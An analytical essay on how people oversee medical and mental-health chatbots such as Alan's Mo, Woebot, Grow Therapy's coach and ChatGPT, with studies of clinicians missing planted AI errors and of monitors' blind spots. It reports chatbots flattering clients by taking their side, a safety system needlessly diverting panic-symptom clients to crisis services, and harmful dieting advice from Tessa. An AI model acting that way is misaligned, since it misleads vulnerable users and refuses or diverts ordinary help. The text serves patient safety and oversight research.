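The French health insurer Alan runs a chat service where members ask a physician medical questions. In 2024 it added a chatbot called Mo, which answers first if the patient agrees. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week randomised experiment with 926 suitable conversations. Alan offered Mo in 474 of them, 340 patients accepted, and 298 finished the conversation.

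A general practitioner (GP) assigned to the conversation must rate each message from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons. The worst rating hides the message from the patient and requires the GP to take over. The GP can also stop Mo at any time, and it does not resume. If the matter is urgent, the GP can phone the patient. When Mo finishes, the GP reads the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

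GPs have to rate every message from Mo, so Alan has ratings even for messages that were poor but not bad enough to hide. The GPs rated 45 of 1,265 messages as poor and hid three. Therabot's published figures count only the times staff intervened, so they don't include poor replies that staff read and let pass.

Mo typically replied in about 12 seconds and patients in just over a minute, so 11 exchanges could take place in the 15 minutes before the first rating was due. Most conversations were much shorter. Mo sent about four messages in each, which at this pace takes five or six minutes, so a GP who used the full 15 minutes might open the first message after the conversation had ended. Lizée and colleagues report that the GPs kept to the limit but give no typical review time, and many messages may have been read much sooner.

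The deadline protects patients well from harm that takes hours or days to develop. If Mo wrongly tells someone to stop a blood pressure drug from tomorrow, or to wait a month before showing a doctor a new lump, the GP can correct the advice long before it matters. The deadline works less well when the patient can act at once. Someone who asks whether a painkiller is safe with their other medicines may have swallowed it by the time the GP objects, leaving the GP able only to limit the damage. If Mo reassures a person who is having a stroke, waiting for the review may delay their treatment by 15 minutes. Hiding a message does not make the patient forget it, though the patient can see that the doctor has removed something.

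Alan kept Mo out of some of the most urgent conversations. Mo's software screened out 640 of 1,566 conversations at the start because they concerned insurance and paperwork or because the patient showed signs of mental distress. This protects patients whose distress is recognisable at the start, but a patient who asked about sleeping tablets and mentioned suicide only later could still have been talking to Mo.

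Prior approval would have been more practical here than in the Therabot trial. Patients in the comparison group, who dealt only with doctors, typically waited 4.8 minutes for each reply. If GPs had approved Mo's messages at that pace, patients would have waited no longer than usual, and a doctor would have read every message before it was sent. Mo would have replied more slowly, though, and its speed may be part of its appeal. Patients rated conversations with Mo slightly higher, at 4.58 out of 5 against 4.42, although only a fifth of patients left a rating.

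The GPs judged none of the 298 conversations dangerous overall, but they marked one as containing potentially dangerous inaccuracies. With a sample this size, the true rate could be as high as about 1.9%. Alan's GPs handled about 36,000 conversations in the first nine months of 2024. If Mo had taken half of them, about 60 would have contained such inaccuracies at the observed rate. The study recorded no harm from the three hidden messages. Most of its authors work for Alan, and the GPs who judged the conversations were also supervising Mo.

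### A depression interview that closes when nobody is watching

Therabot could keep running while Jacobson slept, and Mo can send its next message before its last one has been rated. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes a stricter volunteer scheme, in which the chatbot would shut down whenever no trained observer was signed in.

Besides stopping the interview, the observer could tell the chatbot to correct itself, urge the patient to contact a crisis line, or, with the patient's prior consent, call for help. Meanwhile, the software would look for 14 risk factors for suicide. In a test on 66 dialogues and case descriptions, it agreed with a human rater on 97% of the risk factors. But the dialogues and descriptions came from two books used to train clinicians, and the researchers acknowledge that real conversations are far more ambiguous.

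It may be difficult to find enough observers. Keeping the interview available at all hours would take 168 observer hours a week for each patient it could serve at once. The researchers suggest using clinicians in training, who need patient-contact hours, or a person whom the patient nominates. A nominated relative or friend costs nothing, but the patient may be less candid. The 14 risk factors include sexual abuse, rejection by a partner and regret over sexual experiences, and few people would want to write about those while a brother or husband was reading. The researchers plan to remove names from the transcript, but that won't help if the observer already knows the patient.

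Whether a chatbot should close at night depends on what it is for. This one takes a medical history to recommend an antidepressant, and the history can usually wait until morning. Therabot was itself the treatment, and Jacobson's reason for never ending a chat in a crisis is also a reason to keep it open at night. The strict design has no safety record to compare with Therabot's, because the researchers had not yet built the monitoring component when they published in July 2025.

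### Woebot's automatic checks

Woebot Health, a company in San Francisco, used software to check its chatbot's replies during a trial and had people read them afterwards. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues compared a version of Woebot that used a language model with one that followed fixed rules. They assigned 160 adults to one or the other for two weeks in autumn 2023, and excluded anyone who had a suicide plan or had attempted suicide in the past year.

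A classifier first screened each user message. If it found a clear intention to harm oneself or someone else, it kept the message from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. A second classifier redirected users who went off topic. The model had instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, and other software checked its replies for banned words before the user saw them. Each reply therefore needed approval before it took effect, but the approval was automatic.

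The researchers monitored adverse events during the trial and had guidelines for stopping it if a serious one occurred, but none did. After the trial, two staff members checked each of the 2,207 generated replies and found that none gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. By the rule of three, the true rate of such violations could still be as high as about one in 700.

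A reply could pass this test and still be bad. When a user wrote only that they felt hungover, Woebot answered that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". No rule forbade that reply, but it is a poor one for someone who may be trying to drink less. A clinician reading the messages each evening could have followed up the next day. Instead, more than five weeks would have passed before anyone reviewed a bad reply from the first day of recruitment.

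About a quarter of the people using the generative version wrote at least one message that the classifier flagged. Some of these flags were probably false alarms, but showing users a list of helplines doesn't reveal which. Therabot's staff would have phoned or texted the users to check, but Campellone and colleagues describe no such contact.

Woebot needed a monitor less than Therabot did. Its language model worked within a few short exercises, and the average participant received about 27 generated replies in a conversation of 267 exchanges, so most of what Woebot wrote was presumably scripted. The company had also tested it with 42 invented users. But reading the replies during the trial would have taken little extra work, since there were only about 60 a day and two people were going to read each one anyway. Because the trial was double-blind, the company would have needed readers from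 outside the blinded team, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with the benefit of being able to act on what they found.

### How often trials report a human monitor

Few trials report as much monitoring as Therabot's or Mo's. A 2026 scoping review of generative mental health chatbots found that human oversight during use was limited, few studies monitored adverse events systematically, and plans for referring people in a crisis were often underdeveloped. Its findings appear in *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance Related to Conversational* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 reports on chatbots that offer psychological support to people with cancer.

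Of those 24 reports, 15 mention human or expert oversight. Shen and colleagues also counted experts who helped write a chatbot's content or checked it before release, so not all 15 chatbots necessarily had a human monitor. Only eight reports describe what happens when a patient is in crisis or needs a referral. Some of the others are protocols or simulations with no patients to protect, and some teams may have had unreported safeguards. Four of the 24 assessed safety or adverse events, or planned to. In the other 20, the absence of reported harm could mean that no patient was harmed or that nobody checked for harm.

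## How often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Alan's GPs hid three of Mo's messages, and Therabot's staff corrected the chatbot 13 times, but nobody knows how many mistakes either group missed. Measuring that requires knowing in advance where the mistakes are, so researchers plant errors in AI outputs and count the ones clinicians miss.

### Four bad drafts out of eighteen

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients for doctors to check and send, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained a significant error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19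 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the four AI drafts that contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one doctor caught all four. Five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

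Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent a given faulty draft unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, so at least one doctor in five must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that judged its reviewers by how often they edit would have counted those doctors as careful.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives little reason to think that training helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. It reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

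Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Some of that loss came from not getting good advice, because the comparison group received correct recommendations. The trial can't show how the physicians would have done without any AI.

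In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 people who said they were registered nurses and nine who said they were physicians to accept or reject 21 recommendations each, 11 of which were wrong. The participants came from a paid online panel that did not verify their credentials. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

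Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and they gained or lost points accordingly. This doesn't seem to have made them much more careful. Of the 68 participants, 28 accepted the first wrong recommendation they saw, a lower share than the average over all 11 wrong ones, though some later cases may have been harder. Participants rated wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point lower for trust on a seven-point scale, so many of them may have sensed a problem but accepted the recommendation anyway.

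Specialists also miss the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

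### Deference and lapses of attention

Automation bias starts when the reviewer sees the AI's answer, which offers a plausible account of the case and takes less work to accept than to replace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

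Reviewers may miss an AI's mistakes only partly because the advice comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried.

This kind of deference mainly affects human monitors who approve drafts or recommendations. It also affects those who rely on alerts, because they can take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software did not flag. In mammography, wrong computer prompts have led readers to miss cancers that they had found when reading without help.

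A reviewer can also miss an error because their attention has drifted, even when there is no advice to defer to. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth first measured this in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force became concerned that radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* draws on this research to argue that clinicians should read selected conversations instead of all of them.

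Lapses of attention mostly affect people who watch a long run of good output, such as a physician who watches live chats all day or a researcher who reads thousands of transcript lines. AMIE's monitors were partly protected because they had to talk to the patient in a debrief after each chat. Jacobson, who read Therabot's messages day and night, had less protection. More accurate AI makes this problem worse because there are fewer mistakes to find.

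Reduced vigilance and deference to the AI may both have affected the doctors in Biro's study. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts lowered the doctors' vigilance. But deference seems more likely to explain most of the misses, because the session had only 18 messages and more than a fifth of the drafts were bad.

### Ten errors in a thousand outputs

If an AI system makes a harmful error in one case in 100, 1,000 outputs will contain 10 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them, a much higher share than the doctors in Biro's study caught, will stop six, and four will reach patients. The table shows how many errors reach patients at other rates.

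| Reviewer catches | AI makes 10 errors per 1,000 | AI makes 5 errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 |
| 33% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 8 | 4 |

If a better model cuts errors from 10 to 5 per 1,000, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of them instead of 60%, four errors per 1,000 still reach patients. Patients would be no safer, although the developer would report that the AI system was twice as good.

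Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if reviewers made mistakes independently, because they tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer independently missed 40% of the errors, both would miss only 16%, and 10 errors per 1,000 would fall to 1.6. But three-quarters of the doctors in Biro's study missed the child's ketoacidosis, so even two doctors reading separately would both have missed it more than half the time.

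Reviewers also reject good outputs. If the participants in Choudhury's experiment behaved the same way with this system, they would catch five of the ten errors and reject about 163 of the 990 correct outputs, so only about 3% of their rejections would be right. People would probably reject fewer outputs once they learned that the AI was usually correct, but they would likely catch fewer errors too.

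### Asking for a judgement first

One proposed remedy for deference is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, which reduces over-reliance according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that some over-reliance remains. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each, then showed them the answers from CORA, an AI system that cites its sources, and let them change their own. The errors were CORA's own, not planted for the study.

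In 48 instances, the physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these and abandoned it in 17. The study can't show how many more they would have gotten wrong if they had seen CORA's answer first, because it had no comparison group that did.

Physicians kept their own correct answer 23 times out of 25 when they judged that none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought a source did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the source generously. Even so, checking only whether a source seems to support a claim is not enough to verify the claim.

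Having reviewers answer first also takes time. A doctor who must write a reply before seeing the AI's draft gains little from the draft, and a monitor of a live chat can't write their own version of every message while the chatbot is replying.

### Warnings, explanations and flags

The group behind the trial in Pakistan later tested a warning display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating, which was the average of ratings from three other language models.

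The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. That is an encouraging result, but the trial tested both warnings together and can't show which of them helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones. Language models share some blind spots, and a light that depends on them will stay green when they all make the same mistake. (Another design warns radiologists which individual outputs to doubt.)

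Explanations have been less effective at helping reviewers catch mistakes. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a simulation of remote patient monitoring with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant rated their concern about ten patients from 0 to 10, sometimes with an AI prediction, notes on the relevant data, or both. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was badly wrong, performance fell sharply, even when the notes beside it did not support it. The researchers concluded that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

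*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar finding from an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI advice. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists performed best when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step. The results may be mixed partly because some explanations are harder to check than others. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

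Software can also flag what a text leaves out. *CARE* (2026) tested flags for omissions and invented statements in AI summaries of medical documents. All three clinicians in the test found a larger share of the true omissions with the flags than without, in about the same time per sentence. Three people are too few to establish much, but the result is promising because nothing on the page alerts a reader to a missing fact.

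Software also struggles to notice omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), language models asked to judge clinical notes were good at spotting wrong statements but close to useless at spotting missing ones. They improved when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the best method caught only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. According to the paper, Biro's doctors caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a hospital that replaced its reviewers with such software should not expect it to catch most omissions.

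### Shorter shifts and seeded errors

Giving reviewers more time may not reduce deference much. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but their final estimates were less accurate under pressure. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice, so it can't be compared with the half of wrong recommendations that Choudhury's participants accepted.

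Shorter shifts are meant to help monitors stay attentive. Mackworth found that people kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. None of the clinical experiments described here tested this schedule with people who monitor AI. A programme could still reasonably adopt it, since rotating monitors to other work is easy and Mackworth's finding, though old, is relevant.

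Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A clinic could borrow this idea and seed the drafts its doctors review with known mistakes. The doctors would then see errors more often, and the clinic could measure its own catch rate. But none of these clinical experiments tested whether seeding keeps reviewers alert during routine work.

Measuring precisely how often reviewers catch mistakes requires many deliberately planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. The clinic also needs a reliable way to remove any planted error that the doctor approves, or the test itself could harm a patient. Software can do this for drafts by holding them back briefly, but a live chatbot's message reaches the patient before the monitor can react.

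### Where human review has helped

The doctors in Biro's study reviewed a total of 80 flawed AI drafts and fixed about 27. That is a poor result for a safeguard, but without review all 80 would have been sent uncorrected.

Review can also make answers less accurate, if reviewers replace good answers with bad ones. Chanda's physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers. CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians had rated the citations. The 82.6% and 87.5% figures cover slightly different sets of questions, but the physicians would probably have been more accurate if they had accepted all of CORA's answers. *AI Consilium* reports a similar pattern in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but doctors and AI together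 were not clearly better than the AI alone. An institution that adds a reviewer should therefore check whether the reviewer's changes improve the answers.

Human review has a better record when the reviewers can change the system. Clinicians who read conversations from the coaching chatbot in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* noticed that its safety software was interrupting people who described panic-like symptoms and sending them to crisis services unnecessarily. The company adjusted the thresholds and later found fewer needless interruptions and no loss in detecting real danger, though this is its own assessment, reported without figures. Tessa's early reviewers, who could rewrite its script, also improved it for later users.

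A reviewer who catches one error in three will often fail to protect the particular patient whose message is on the screen, but can still be good at finding recurring faults. A fault in the system produces the same error repeatedly. If the reviewer has an independent one-in-three chance of catching it each time, the probability of missing it ten times in a row is (2/3)^10, or under 2%. The chances are not really independent, since a reviewer who doesn't know that some advice is dangerous will miss it every time.

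### From written cases to live patients

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of AI diagnostic support have used written cases. In that study, the AI made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, and there too the results showed signs of over-reliance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a real-time scan.

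The biggest difference between these experiments and routine care is how common errors are. For participants who received planted errors, between 22% and 52% of the outputs were wrong. Alan's GPs rated fewer than 4% of Mo's messages as poor. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports a two-month pilot in which software drafted 7,545 notes from doctors' visits with patients. Physicians evaluated 356 of them and found significant errors in about 5%. When errors are this rare, reviewers' attention is likely to slip more than it did in the experiments, so they may catch a smaller share of the errors.

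In other ways, reviewers in a clinic are better placed to catch mistakes than study participants. A doctor who knows the patient may notice a mistake that a stranger would miss, and has more reason to care about it than a paid online panellist. Reviewers in a clinic can also check the chart, phone the patient or ask a colleague.

The evidence from live care doesn't show which effect is larger. In Taylor's pilot, doctors left 15% of the notes unedited, though some of those may have needed no changes. The average share of the AI's words that a doctor changed ranged from 2% to 69%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, checked whether doctors had copied the AI's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which is fairly good evidence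 against wholesale copying. But the researchers planted no errors, and a doctor who accepted one dangerous suggestion in 50 would hardly change the overall pattern.

The results apply best to doctors who approve drafts, because Biro's doctors did almost exactly that. They apply less well to live monitoring, where the physician reads an unfinished conversation and has to decide whether to interrupt. Researchers could test live monitoring without risk to patients by having actors chat with a system that makes a scripted error in, say, one conversation in 30, and counting how often the monitor steps in.

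## An AI therapy coach whose monitor alerts the therapist

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 therapists and other mental health clinicians, has a coaching chatbot that alerts a client's own therapist to serious danger. The company described this system in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* in September 2026, after ten months and 352,649 conversations.

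The coach helps clients reflect and practise skills from therapy. Its instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan, guide someone through trauma or handle a crisis. When a client raises one of these, it should refer them to their therapist.

The programme averaged about 1,160 conversations a day. If a clinician needed five minutes to read each one, Grow Therapy would need about 17 full-time readers, which would be expensive but conceivable for a network of this size. The company's stronger argument against reading every conversation is that people watching for rare events soon lose concentration.

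### One message on a Friday night

Suppose a client writes to the coach at 11 p.m. on a Friday that she can't see the point of going on. Two language models receive the message at the same time. One drafts the coach's reply, and the other only assesses whether the client may be in danger, for example from suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms, a violent partner or a medical emergency. The second model considers the context instead of searching for particular words, so it should be able to tell a suicidal client from one who is "dying of embarrassment". The client receives the coach's reply only if the second model finds no safety problem.

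At a lower level of concern, the system checks in with the client. It might ask someone who describes conflict at home whether they feel safe there, or encourage someone who mentions drinking to talk to their therapist. The therapist apparently gets no alert at this level and would learn about the problem only from the client or by reading the chat.

At a higher level, which this client's message would probably reach, the system pauses the conversation, shows her the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline number and notifies her therapist through the company's online portal. The therapist can read the conversation and decides whether the client may use the coach again. Therapists can also switch the coach off at any time, for one client or all of them.

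A treating therapist is in many ways an ideal monitor, because they know the client, have the training to judge what she meant and can phone her. They are also unlikely to tire of false alarms, because each therapist would get so few alerts. More than half of the network's clinicians, or at least 12,500 people, have a client who uses the coach. If one conversation in 500 triggered an alert, these clinicians would receive about 700 alerts between them in ten months, and most would receive none. But a therapist who has never had an alert has little reason to check for one on a Friday night.

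The company gives no figure for how soon therapists read the alerts. Therabot's software paged its team, whereas a notice in a portal may wait until the therapist next logs in. If that is 9 a.m. on Monday, the detection delay in this example is 58 hours. Until then, the client has a hotline number but no coach. Therabot's developers, by contrast, let the chatbot keep talking during a crisis. Pausing the chat prevents the coach from making things worse, but it is much easier to defend if a person contacts the client soon afterwards. An on-call clinician could take over any alert that the therapist hasn't opened within, say, 15 minutes, but the company doesn't mention having one.

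### Two faults that clinicians found

The second model checks the client's messages for danger, so it can easily miss the coach's mistakes. Sharon Maxwell asked Tessa a harmless question about support for eating disorders, and nothing in it would have triggered a monitor that checked only the user's messages to stop the dieting advice that followed. Nearly half of the interventions by Therabot's staff corrected something the chatbot had written.

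Grow Therapy relies mainly on a later review to find the coach's mistakes. A separate language model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Clinical psychologists and social workers then read a selection, giving priority to conversations in which the safety system intervened and reading a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long ones. They also read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag, to look for problems that no model detected.

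One fault the reviewers found was that clients with panic-like symptoms were needlessly referred to crisis resources. The company reduced these referrals by adjusting the safety system's thresholds. A panic attack can feel like dying, so software might mistake a description of one for an emergency. But such an adjustment can also make the system miss real emergencies, and the company gives no figures to show that it didn't. A convincing check would run a large set of messages from known crises through the old and new settings and compare how many each one caught.

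The coach's other fault was taking the client's side in disputes with other people instead of helping the client examine their own part. The company gives the example of an invented client who complains that a friend uses bipolar disorder as an excuse for being mean. The coach has heard only the client's side, but it calls the friendship unhealthy, suggests distance and praises the client's patience. Such a reply would be pleasant to read, and nothing in the client's messages would set off a crisis alarm.

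The reviewers traced this fault to the coach's memory. The more of the client's version of events the model was given, the more it adopted the client's view. Engineers reduced how much earlier conversation the model could access, and its scores for avoiding flattery improved. But a coach with a shorter memory may miss something important, such as a client's remark last week that she had doubled her dose of sleeping tablets. The company doesn't report whether the change caused problems of this kind.

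### How many problems the scores miss

Clinicians judged conversations to be low quality about four times as often when the scoring model had flagged them as when it hadn't. This is good evidence that the flags help reviewers find bad conversations. It doesn't show how many of the bad conversations they find, because that also depends on how many conversations the model flags, which the company doesn't report.

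For example, suppose the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 conversations. If 20% of the flagged conversations and 5% of the others are bad, there are 200 bad conversations among the flagged ones and 450 among the rest. More than two-thirds of the bad conversations would then be among those that reviewers mostly leave unread.

The general formula doesn't depend on how common bad conversations are. If the model flags a share f of all conversations, and flagged ones are four times as likely to be bad, then the flagged pile contains 4f / (1 + 3f) of the bad ones:

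| Share of conversations flagged | Share of bad conversations in the flagged pile |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

The fourfold figure may also be too high. If the clinicians knew which conversations the model had flagged, some may have looked harder for faults in those and judged the others more leniently. The company doesn't mention hiding the flags from them.

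A low-quality conversation is also different from a missed crisis, since the coach can overlook a hint of suicide in a warm and sensible chat, and a clumsy chat can be safe. The random sample of unflagged conversations could reveal missed crises only if it were large. Even if clinicians had read 3,000 of them and found no missed crisis, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, or about 350 missed crises across the programme. The company does not publish the size of its sample or the number of missed crises that reviewers found in it.

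It could estimate the miss rate without waiting for real crises. Before releasing a new version, its staff already test the coach on simulated clients, including one who asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine. The share of simulated crises that the safety model misses would be very useful to a therapist deciding whether to allow the coach, and publishing it would not expose anyone's private conversations.

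The reviewers were less likely to judge a low-scoring conversation problematic if the safety system had stepped in during it. The company's explanation is that the intervention had often already moved the chat towards what the client needed. That is plausible, but the finding also means that low-scoring conversations were most likely to be bad when the safety system had not stepped in.

The company also reports that clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and showed more motivation or readiness to act in 64.9%. These are automated ratings without a comparison group, and a coach that agreed with everything clients said might score well on both.

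Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy. The other two are at Stanford University; one advises the company and the other collaborates with it on research. In June 2026, Grow Therapy (2026) also announced a research partnership with Stanford to develop safety standards for AI in mental health. The authors deserve some credit for describing two faults in their own product. But the company says it has fixed both, and readers can't tell what else the reviewers found.

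### Harms that build up slowly

Even a monitor that caught every crisis could miss other harms caused by a chatbot. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, argue that developers have concentrated on suicide and self-harm because these harms are visible and carry legal risks. Over weeks or months, a chatbot might also make someone dependent on it, take the place of their relationships, help them avoid what they fear or reinforce distorted beliefs. None of these harms requires a dangerous message, so software that looks for such messages will not detect them.

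A man with social anxiety might ask a chatbot most evenings whether he can skip the next day's lunch with colleagues, and the chatbot might kindly agree that he should look after himself. Any one of these replies might be reasonable, but after three months he could be eating alone every day and feeling more anxious.

Williams and colleagues base their remedy on the supervision of human therapists, in which someone else regularly reviews how treatment is going. Software would track how a person's conversations change between sessions, with a clear escalation path for worrying patterns. They point to SIM-VAIL, an early research framework for measuring how seemingly supportive replies add up to sustain a person's problems.

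This is a strong argument that current monitors have a blind spot, but it doesn't establish how many people are harmed in ways the monitors miss. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Nick Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, also lists unhealthy dependence among the risks of using AI without human oversight. Dependence is hard to measure from transcripts alone. A client who starts using a coach every night may be getting worse because of the coach, or may be using it more because life has become harder. Telling these apart would require a comparison group.

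Grow Therapy's later review covers part of the blind spot. The scoring model rates whether the coach encourages dependence, and clinicians found the coach's habit of siding with clients, the kind of fault Williams and colleagues have in mind. But the model scores one conversation at a time, so a client could have 90 acceptable conversations in 90 days and still rely on the coach too much. The reviewers read a larger share of the unusually long conversations, but the company doesn't mention looking for clients who use the coach unusually often.

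The therapist is best placed to notice a slow change because they see the client regularly and can read the chats, but the system alerts them only to emergencies. A monthly note on how often each client used the coach and what they talked about would take little effort to produce and would give the therapist something to raise at the next appointment.

### Chatbots with no therapist to alert

Robert Levenson, another contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, expects some chatbot users to come to harm that the software fails to detect. He argues that we should compare how often this happens with how often human therapists miss crises.

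Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her mother said that Rottenberg's human therapist did not know she was suicidal. Rottenberg had confided in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry, in conversations that fill nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended the 988 line, but it had no way to contact her therapist.

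A coach like Grow Therapy's would have had a therapist to alert. But a person who is hiding suicidal thoughts from their therapist may also hide them from a chatbot whose conversations the therapist can read. Grow Therapy acknowledges that clients could switch to a general-purpose chatbot, though it believes they generally see the benefits of a supervised one.

Many people confide in general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. NPR calculates that this amounts to 1.35 million people a week, based on 900 million users.

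In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults a feature called Trusted Contact. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in with the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company aims to complete the review in under an hour.

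In this human review, unlike most of the monitoring in earlier cases, the reviewers approve the alert and not the chatbot's replies. Their review protects contacts from false alarms and users from needless exposure, but it slows the alert somewhat. OpenAI does not describe pausing the chat during the review. Users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who sees the warning and doesn't want the contact to know might try to do so before the reviewers finish.

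For teenagers, the alert goes to a parent or guardian who has linked their account to the teenager's. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a similar sequence, in which software detects a possible serious self-harm concern and trained reviewers look for signs of acute distress. These alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. Either person can unlink the accounts, but the parent gets a notice if the teenager does.

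| | Grow Therapy's coach | ChatGPT with a trusted contact | ChatGPT with a linked parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert | The client's therapist | One adult the user chose | The parent or guardian |
| Human review before the alert | None described | Yes | Yes |
| What the recipient can read | The conversation | A general reason for concern | The type of concern, with links to support |
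| What the recipient can stop | All use of the coach | Nothing | Some features, and use during set hours |
| Published speed | None | Aim of under an hour for the review | None |

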